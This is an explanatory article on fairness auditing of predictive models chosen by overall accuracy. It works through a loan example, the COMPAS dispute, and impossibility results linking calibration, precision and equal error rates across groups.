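# Fairness and accuracy when a model is chosen on one overall score and then audited by group

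## Choosing a model by one score and auditing it by group

Banks, welfare offices, courts, employers and hospitals use statistical models to predict things about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a benefit claim deserves a closer look, or whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers build these models from records of past cases, using software that finds patterns linking facts on file, such as income or earlier arrests, to what happened afterwards. The same records can yield many different models, and the developer has to choose one. Developers usually choose by a headline metric, a single overall figure such as accuracy (the share of people for whom the prediction is correct). A group audit, which compares the model's errors or decisions between groups such as men and women or Black and white applicants, comes only after this choice.

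The model with the best overall score generally has different error rates in different groups. The debate over how to interpret these differences is older than machine learning. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, specialists in educational testing were already working with similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.

### From many candidates to one

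In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) chose models by accuracy and then audited them by group, in unusually explicit steps. They divided each dataset into three parts. On the first, which held 60 per cent of the records, they trained 1,000 models, running each of twenty learning methods fifty times with different randomly drawn settings. Because a model can fit the quirks of its training records, they ranked the models on a second, held-out part. They picked the most accurate after tuning every model's cut-offs for accuracy alone, without considering fairness. On the third part, they measured accuracy again, along with the gap in error rates between racial groups. They did this to compare remedies for that gap, but working developers follow the same order of steps.

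In American consumer lending, the practice of auditing a model only after building it is partly deliberate. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. One lawyer said that at some firms the modelling team develops the best-performing model and then tests it for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on a protected group. Many other firms separate the two tasks. The modellers never receive data on race, because the firms fear that any use of it in building a model would count as illegal discrimination, and a second team holds the data and runs the audit. In some of these firms the modellers may not even see the results. One engineer described modellers who were told only that they had to change the model and had no way of knowing how.

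The headline metric varies by firm. Some lenders use plain accuracy. Others use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. Others use the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and borrowers who do not, or a forecast of dollars lost. Modellers can be very strict about small differences in these figures. One person interviewed by Black and colleagues had met some who had a model with a KS of 0.5 and would not consider an alternative at 0.49.

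Choosing strictly by one score has a drawback, since models that nearly tie on that score can differ greatly in the audit. Researchers call this model multiplicity, the existence of many models with nearly the same overall score but different predictions for individuals or groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) concludes from it that lenders should actively search among such models. The search may find what American law calls a less discriminatory alternative. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) describe the legal procedure in *Algorithmic UDAP*. A plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice produces unequal outcomes, and the lender may then offer a business justification. To answer it, the plaintiff must show that another practice would serve the same business interest with less disparity.

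The audit does not have to come last for any technical reason. In *Aequitas*, a paper on an open-source audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) recommend that data scientists audit the candidate models before selecting one. They recommend that policymakers then audit the selected model before accepting it, and again at intervals once it is in use.

### A loan example

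Most of these models first produce a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. A lender, for example, approves everyone above the threshold and refuses everyone below it. Public agencies with a fixed number of inspectors or housing places often take the highest-scoring cases until they run out of capacity, so their capacity in effect sets the threshold.

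Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and a model that gives each applicant one of four scores. The score is a probability of repaying, and it is calibrated within each group. This means that among applicants in either group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60 per cent would repay. Calibration describes applicants who share a score as a whole, so one applicant's own probability may differ from the score. Multiplying the number of applicants with each score by that score gives the number who would repay.

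| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | A: would default | B: applicants | B: would repay | B: would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 500 | 100 | 400 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 300 | 120 | 180 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Approve |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 20 | Approve |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 1,000 | 360 | 640 | |

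The lender approves every applicant with a score above 0.5, which maximises accuracy because it predicts the more likely outcome each time. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and 0.5 is the right threshold when they cost the same. A lender would weigh them differently. *Classification* supposes, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan brings in.

Each decision falls into one of four cells, which make up the confusion matrix. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. All the basic measures are fractions calculated from the counts in these four cells.

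| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | approved, repay | 180 + 240 = 420 | 60 + 80 = 140 |
| False positives (FP) | approved, default | 120 + 60 = 180 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| False negatives (FN) | refused, would repay | 40 + 80 = 120 | 100 + 120 = 220 |
| True negatives (TN) | refused, would default | 160 + 120 = 280 | 400 + 180 = 580 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 540 / 1,000 = 54% | 360 / 1,000 = 36% |
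| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 720 / 1,000 = 72% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 420 / 540 = 78% | 140 / 360 = 39% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 180 / 460 = 39% | 60 / 640 = 9% |

Over both groups, 1,420 of the 2,000 decisions are right, an accuracy of 71 per cent. An applicant who would repay has a 78 per cent chance of a loan in group A and a 39 per cent chance in group B. A developer who compared only accuracy by group might well miss this difference, since the two figures are 70 and 72 per cent and the group with fewer loans has the higher one.

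The two findings fit together because accuracy is a weighted average of success on two different kinds of people:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Accuracy in group A is 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61, or 0.42 + 0.28. In group B it is 0.36 × 0.39 + 0.64 × 0.91, or 0.14 + 0.58. Most of group B's accuracy therefore comes from correct refusals, which are common because most of its applicants would default, and these make up for poor results among the people who would have paid. The lender makes a similar number of mistakes in each group, 300 in A and 280 in B, but 220 of those in B are refusals of good borrowers, compared with 120 in A.

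Using the AUC as the headline metric would not expose the difference. The same counts give similar AUCs, about 0.75 in group A and 0.72 in group B, because the AUC measures how well the score ranks people within a group, regardless of where the threshold falls. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a similar problem in an audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America. At its working threshold, the model had a true positive rate of 73 percent, so it missed roughly one in four of the children it should have detected. The auditors advised showing caseworkers that rate instead of the ROC figure (the AUC is the area under the ROC curve), to help them understand what the model misses.

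### Four conditions an audit can test

An audit needs a standard of equality, and there are several. Here, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, D = 1 means that the applicant is approved, S is the score and G is the group.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equalized odds, or error-rate parity, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
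- Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds with y = 1, the true positive rate.
- Calibration within each group requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s for every score s and both groups.

The loan model meets the last condition and fails the others by a wide margin. Cruz and Hardt measure a violation of equalized odds by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, here the 39-point gap in true positive rates. Saleiro and colleagues use ratios, with an example passing range of 0.8 to 1.25 based on the "80% rule" in American discrimination law. Group B falls below that range on selection rate (a third of group A's), true positive rate (half) and false positive rate (about a quarter).

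Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they found demographic parity inadequate. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And where base rates differ, even a perfect model violates it. In the loan example, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 54 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B. Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

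Demographic parity still has a practical advantage. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome, which is why many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. Calculating error rates requires reliable outcome data, which are not always available.

Their hypothetical mortgage example also shows that a classifier can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds and still be no better than drawing lots. The base rates in its two groups are 33 and 10 per cent. In each group, the classifier marks as eligible 30 per cent of the applicants who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, so it meets both criteria.

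### When "positive" is a burden

In the loan example, a positive decision is a benefit, so a false negative wrongs the applicant. In fraud detection or policing, a positive is usually a person the model flags, so the harmful error is a false positive. Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check that selected applications for social assistance for further investigation, and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked them, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. In the confusion matrix that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, used for this model, a true positive is an applicant whose application did warrant investigation. A false positive is therefore an applicant who faces an unwarranted investigation.

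Papers differ in which class they call positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which studies systems that warn advisers which students are likely to fail, defines the positive class as students predicted to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom advisers overlook. A false negative is a successful student who takes an advising slot that someone else needed and also risks stigma.

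Swapping which outcome is called positive changes neither accuracy nor equalized odds, because equalized odds covers both the true and false positive rates. It does change equal opportunity, which covers only the true positive rate. If "positive" meant "will default" in the loan example, the true positive rate would be the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, 61 per cent in A and 91 per cent in B, and equalising it would not directly help the good borrowers in group B. Hardt and colleagues assume that the positive is the advantaged outcome. In a fraud model where the positive is fraud, an auditor who applies their condition without swapping the labels equalises the rate at which fraudsters are caught, which does not directly protect honest customers.

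Which errors matter most also depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Saleiro and colleagues advise auditors to look at false positives when the intervention is punitive and at false negatives when it offers help. In the Latin American audit, the model predicted high risk for children with national citizenship at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children. Because the model was supposed to find children in need of support, the auditors worried that it overlooked migrant children, who were probably under-represented in the data. In a police model, the same disparity would look like a burden on citizens.

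The best-known real case of similar accuracy with unequal errors is COMPAS, a commercial score that officials in Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 defendants for two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Its tables imply an accuracy of 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants. But among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score.

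These figures have held up better than some others in the analysis. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, but the error had little effect on accuracy or on the false positive and false negative rates. The score's maker, equivant, objected in *Response to ProPublica* that the comparison ignored the two groups' different base rates. The loan example supports this objection, since a score calibrated in both groups produced the same sort of gap there. The gap can therefore arise without any fault in the score. Whether defendants who did not reoffend should bear it is a separate question that counting errors cannot settle.

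### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof holds for every dataset that meets its assumptions, so it can establish that a gap must arise or that closing it must involve some loss, but not how large either will be for a particular lender. Benchmark experiments measure both, mostly on public data such as census records, where no real loans are at stake. Searches among equally accurate models test whether a fairer one was available, though a search that finds none may have been too narrow. Evidence from deployed systems comes closest to showing what happens to people, but it is scarce, and several things usually change at once. Interviews, surveys and compliance records help show what developers and officials do with audit results, though people may describe their own conduct too favorably. All of this evidence except the proofs depends on audits, which can be wrong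 when a group is small or the recorded outcomes are unreliable, and tests of audits measure how large those errors are.

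## Mathematical results: why the highest-scoring model errs unequally

The loan model in the first section was as accurate as its scores allowed, yet good borrowers in group B were half as likely as those in group A to get a loan. Such gaps can arise even when a model estimates everyone's risk perfectly. They can also come from the size of the groups, the kind of model, or how much information the data contain about each person. Developers can do more about some of these causes than others.

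### Why a single threshold maximises accuracy

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, p. "True" here means true given what is on file: among all applicants with the same file, a share p would repay. Approving such an applicant is the right decision with probability p, and refusing is right with probability 1 − p. If d is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the chance that the decision is right is

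d × p + (1 − d) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + d × (2p − 1)

The lender's choice affects only the last term, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5. Overall accuracy is the average of these chances over all applicants, and the lender can decide on each applicant separately. The lender therefore maximises accuracy by approving everyone with p above 0.5 and refusing everyone with p below it, whichever group they belong to. In the loan example, approving the 300 applicants in group B who score 0.4 would correct 120 wrong refusals but turn 180 right refusals into bad loans, a net loss of 60 correct decisions.

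Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved a more general result for the decision to detain defendants before trial. They maximised the violent crime that detention prevents minus the cost of detention, where c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Detaining someone whose risk of violent crime is p adds p − c to this total and releasing them adds nothing, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c. Setting c to 0.5 gives the rule that maximises accuracy. They also showed that a single threshold remains best when the number of places is fixed, as it is for many public agencies.

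The threshold depends on the costs of the errors, not on the distribution of scores, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes in restating the result. At the six-to-one cost of a default mentioned earlier, the lender should approve only applicants in either group whose probability of repaying is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The argument assumes that an error costs the same whoever suffers it. If detention did more social harm in one group than in another, the best rule could have two thresholds.

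### Why the same threshold produces different error rates

At any fixed threshold, a group's false positive rate depends on how its members' risks are distributed. A group's base rate is the average of its members' true probabilities, so two groups with different base rates must have different risk distributions, whatever features the model uses.

In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending and applied one threshold that would detain 30 per cent of defendants. The rule would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, and 14 per cent of white defendants who did not. The pattern also appears in medicine. In the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults. About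 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, they would screen 79 per cent of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 per cent of the white Americans without it.

Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Suppose that 40 per cent of applicants would repay in each of two further groups, C and D. Everyone in group C has a 0.4 probability of repaying, while in group D half have a probability of 0.2 and half have 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender rejects every good borrower in group C but accepts three quarters of those in group D. This may happen even if people in the two groups behave the same way, because the lender may have less useful information about group C, and better features spread the estimated probabilities further apart.

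Moving the common threshold does not generally equalise the groups' error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and a score that is calibrated by construction, and finds a gap in error rates across the whole range of thresholds. The 2023 paper contains a proof that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best rule violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist only where the distributions line up exactly, which has zero probability in a set drawn at random. The proof covers risks that vary continuously, so it excludes perfect prediction, where every probability is 0 or 1 and there are no errors.

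### Whether an error gap is evidence of discrimination

Economists and statisticians knew this difficulty from studies of police searches and call it infra-marginality. The margin is the point at which a decision changes, such as the level of suspicion just high enough for a search, and groups are held to different standards when their margins differ. But search rates and error rates are averages over people who may be far from the margin. In a hypothetical case in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), police search blue drivers at 25 per cent suspicion and red drivers only at 30 per cent. Yet the usual tests, which compare how often police search each group and how often they find something, suggest discrimination against the red drivers. The tests give the wrong result because guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group.

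Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) apply the same objection to audits of models in the earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They deliberately worsened a model of violent reoffending by giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the average score of the combined group. With the detention threshold fixed at 25 per cent, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell until it matched the white rate. By then the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This is a good argument against comparing false positive rates alone, though an auditor who also compared true positive rates would probably notice the damage.

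Their other example is harder to answer. Suppose prosecutors begin charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The number of Black defendants wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who do not reoffend grows, so their false positive rate falls. The audit result improves even though the policy arguably makes Black communities worse off.

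In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) goes further, arguing that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. Long imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. Their cut-off wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who would fit and 40 of the 80 men who would. To equalise these rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride and the same chance of being too tall. Long overstates the case in adding that the group with the higher base rate necessarily has the higher false positive rate. A group in which everyone had a probability of 0.45 would have no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, although its base rate is higher than group D's.

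The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives the main reply in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness concerns what to do, which also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, a doctor may rightly treat a baby for rabies while believing that the baby almost certainly does not have it. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. ProPublica's COMPAS figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios do not in themselves make a model unfair, but she considers them a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model compounds an earlier injustice, particularly when the group has been mistreated in the past.

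Both sides agree that a gap is not proof, but they disagree about whether it is a useful warning. A hypothetical case from Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) suggests that it can be. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20 per cent. A malicious official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores this information for white defendants and scores them all at 20. The scores are calibrated in both groups and everyone faces the same threshold of 30 per cent, yet the official detains only Black defendants. An auditor who checked only the threshold and calibration would find nothing wrong. An auditor who compared false positive rates would find a rate of zero for white defendants and a positive rate for Black defendants, but would still have to examine the features to learn whether the cause was withheld information or a real difference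 in risk.

### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

Developers do not know the true probabilities and have to estimate them. They usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a penalty that grows with the distance between a prediction and what happened. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out which fairness conditions follow when developers do only this. Their benchmark is the best possible score, which gives each person's true probability given both the features and the group. Let ε be the model's average loss minus the benchmark's. When the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome, they prove that

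calibration gap ≤ 4√ε

separation gap ≥ (unexplained share × base-rate variation) − 2√ε

The calibration gap is the average distance between a score and the rate of positives among people in the same group with that score. The separation gap is the average distance between the mean score of people in a group with a given outcome and the mean score of everyone with that outcome. The unexplained share is the part of the variance in outcomes that the features and group cannot predict. Base-rate variation is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall rate.

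As a model approaches the benchmark, ε and the calibration gap shrink to zero, but the separation gap cannot fall below the product in the second line. In the loan example, if the score captures everything the lender could know, the unexplained share is 0.79. The base rates of 54 and 36 per cent are each 9 points from the overall 45, so the separation gap must be at least 0.79 × 0.09, or about 0.07, which is also its actual value. Good borrowers have an average score of 0.63 in group A and 0.47 in group B. This result gives a minimum size for the separation gap, whereas the better-known impossibility theorems show only that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible in most cases.

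The bound on calibration is fairly loose. Even an ε of 0.0025 allows an average calibration gap of 0.2. The bound is looser still for small groups. For a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, it is three times as wide as for the other 90 per cent.

In experiments, the tendency was stronger than the bound requires. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard model for estimating probabilities, to predict which of 48,842 people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. The scores were close to calibrated by gender and by race, even when the model's inputs excluded those attributes. More training data reduced the remaining miscalibration but not the separation gap.

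Calibration follows only if the model is flexible enough, the training data are plentiful, and the features roughly reveal the group wherever group membership matters to the outcome. The last condition fails in the diabetes study. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that uses only those two features underestimates their risk. At that model's nominal threshold of 1.5 per cent, the actual risk is about 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients.

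These theorems also concern the loss used in training, which is often not the overall metric used to choose a model. Accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold, and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A developer who uses either metric to choose among trained models can therefore pick one that is badly calibrated.

### How group size dilutes errors in the headline metric

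Overall error is an average of the groups' errors, weighted by their size:

overall error = share of group 1 × error in group 1 + share of group 2 × error in group 2

If a group makes up 10 per cent of the data, ten extra points of error in that group raise the overall error by only one point. Suppose one model errs on 20 per cent of people in both the majority and the minority, and another errs on 19 per cent of the majority and 28 per cent of the minority. The second model's overall error is 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 28, or 19.9 per cent, so it is chosen over the first, whose overall error is 20 per cent. With these group sizes, a one-point drop in the majority's error more than offsets any rise of less than nine points in the minority's.

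The true positive rate affects overall accuracy even less, because it covers only the group's positives. If 36 per cent of the minority are positive, a ten-point fall in their true positive rate lowers overall accuracy by 0.36 points. When a developer measures an accuracy of 80 per cent on 2,000 held-out records, chance typically moves the result by nearly a point. A developer who selects a model by accuracy would therefore often miss a serious decline in how well it serves a small group.

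Group size also affects training. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) examines a single straight line fitted to two groups whose features are measured with error. The error makes the line flatter than the true relationship and pulls predictions towards the population average. That average is closer to the majority group's average, so the line fits the majority better, even though the true relationship is the same in both groups.

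A larger group does not always get better predictions. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3 per cent of the data and white patients made up 71 per cent. Black patients had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients. Group size does not explain that difference, and neither does base rate, since 10 to 11 per cent of both groups died in hospital.

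### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split each group's error into noise, bias and variance, which can help explain why a model errs more on one group than another. Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available features. The other two are defined using many models of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size, that take a majority vote on each person. Bias is the error that arises where this vote differs from the best possible prediction, and variance is the error that arises where a single model differs from the vote. With an adjustment for cases where one mistake cancels another, a group's error is the sum of the three, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. The same split works for false positive and false negative rates.

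Invented figures show how a developer could use it:

| Part of the error | Majority | Minority | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point | A different kind of model |
| Variance | 2 points | 8 points | 6 points | More training data |
| Noise | 8 points | 10 points | 2 points | Better features |
| Total | 12 points | 21 points | 9 points | |

Here the obvious step would be to collect more data, especially on the minority. A more flexible model could remove at most one point of the gap and might increase the variance. Only new information about each person can reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap with the existing features unless it adds bias or variance. They argue that most fairness remedies add bias or variance in this way, which makes sense only if the model is already close to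 the best possible and no better features are available.

If the scores in the loan example are the true probabilities, its whole 39-point gap in true positive rates is noise. Neither a different model nor more records of the same kind would narrow it, but a new feature might. Suppose a new feature divided the 300 applicants in group B who score 0.4 into 150 with a probability of 0.7 and 150 with a probability of 0.1. The lender would approve the first 150, of whom 105 would repay. Group B's true positive rate would rise from 39 to 68 per cent, and its accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent. Its false positive rate would also rise, from 9 to 16 per cent, which is closer to group A's rate of 39 per cent.

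On real data, the benefit of a larger training set depended on the kind of error. Chen and colleagues predicted income from census records and found that the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40 per cent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They extrapolated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The gap in false positive rates was already about 8 points with the full dataset, so more data would do little to reduce it. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men, which suggests that features with more detail about those jobs might help.

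A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are harder to measure because they are defined relative to a best possible prediction that nobody has. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that experimenters often cannot estimate either one directly. In the income data, one method put the noise at 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women, while another put it at 0.1 to 4 per cent for men and 0.1 to 2.7 per cent for women. The first method's estimates suggest a real difference between the groups, but the second method's ranges overlap enough to be compatible with no difference. In practice, splitting error into these parts is more useful for deciding what to try next than for proving that a gap is unavoidable.

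### The assumption that the labels are right

All these results assume the recorded outcome is true, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in the labels outside their analysis. The Broward County data record arrests, not offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model could therefore estimate the probability of arrest perfectly and still overstate the risk that a Black defendant will offend. An audit using the same arrest records would not reveal the error, and training on more of them would only make the model better at predicting arrests.

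## Mathematical results: what equal error rates cost

A lender would have to give something up to close the 39-point gap in true positive rates. Arithmetic links a group's error rates to its base rate and to the model's precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect model cannot have both the same precision and the same error rates in the two groups.

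### Precision and error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the link while examining the dispute over COMPAS. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The true positives number N × p × TPR, and the false positives number N × (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. Putting the two counts into that ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives

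FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The loan model's precision is 70 per cent in both groups, since 420 of the 600 approved applicants in group A repay and 140 of the 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17 | 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56 |
| (1 − precision) / precision | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 |
| True positive rate | 0.78 | 0.39 |
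| Product, the false positive rate | 0.39 | 0.09 |

If the lender could raise group B's true positive rate to 78 per cent without losing precision, group B's false positive rate would be 19 per cent, about half of group A's. Unless the model approved no good borrowers or no bad ones, only a change in precision or in the base rates could remove the remaining difference in false positive rates.

In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Both figures come from ProPublica's files and are inflated by the data-processing error described earlier. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for the two groups at high-risk cut-offs of 4 or more on its ten-point scale. With those base rates, if precision and true positive rates were both equal across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still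 be about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

A gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a high score added one year, ProPublica's false positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend received sentences about 80 days longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

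### Calibration and equal average scores

Precision and error rates depend on the threshold, but the conflict usually remains when a developer judges the scores themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative. They proved that a score can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates.

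Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Let u be the average score of the positives and v the average score of the negatives, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p(A) = p(A) × u + (1 − p(A)) × v

p(B) = p(B) × u + (1 − p(B)) × v

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(A) − p(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (u − v). If the base rates differ, u − v must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0.

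When two groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may have to be useless to do so. In the earlier example, groups C and D have the same base rate, but the lender can distinguish between applicants only in group D. To meet all three conditions, it would have to give everyone in group D a score of 0.4 and discard what it knows about them.

Allowing small violations of the three conditions does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Smola and Smola quantified this. In the loan example, good borrowers in group A score on average 0.37 below what a perfect model would give them, and bad borrowers score 0.43 above. Multiplying the sum, 0.80, by the 18-point difference in base rates gives 0.14. This is a weighted average of two gaps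 between the groups' average scores, one among good borrowers and one among bad borrowers. To cut that average to 0.02 and stay calibrated, the lender would have to reduce the sum to 0.11, which would take a far better model.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a developer can keep a model calibrated while meeting one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates across groups, but only one.

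### The cheapest way to equalise true positive rates

The impossibility theorems show that a developer must give something up, but not how much. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked how much accuracy a developer must lose to reach a given level of fairness. They studied demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Their answer starts from the individual decision. As shown earlier, reversing the best decision for someone with probability p of repaying loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average. Reversals are therefore cheap near the threshold of 0.5 and expensive far from it. For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson proved that the most accurate rule approves an applicant when

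p > 0.5 + λ × (q − k)

Here q is the probability, given the applicant's file, that the applicant belongs to the group with the higher selection rate. λ is the weight the developer gives to fairness, and k is a constant. For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p instead of shifting the threshold. If the model may use group membership directly, both rules reduce to a separate threshold for each group.

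In the loan example, raising group B's true positive rate by one percentage point means lending to 3.6 more good borrowers. The lender loses the fewest correct decisions by making nine extra loans to applicants who score 0.4. Each loan loses 0.2 correct decisions, or 1.8 in all. Lowering group A's rate by one point means refusing 5.4 good borrowers, which takes nine refusals among applicants who score 0.6 and also loses 1.8 correct decisions. The lender therefore loses the same number of correct decisions whether it closes the gap by raising group B's rate or lowering group A's. The table also includes two policies that satisfy equalized odds. Its counts are averages, because some policies choose at random among applicants with the same score.

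| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Correct decisions out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.5 | 600 | 200 | 78%, 39% | 39%, 9% | 1,420 |
| Equal opportunity, mostly by adding loans in B | 550 | 500 | 72%, 72% | 35%, 38% | 1,350 |
| Equal opportunity, mostly by refusing loans in A | 300 | 250 | 44%, 44% | 13%, 14% | 1,350 |
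| Equalized odds, the most accurate policy | 288 | 233 | 43%, 43% | 13%, 13% | 1,346 |
| Equalized odds with more loans | 563 | 500 | 72%, 72% | 38%, 38% | 1,338 |

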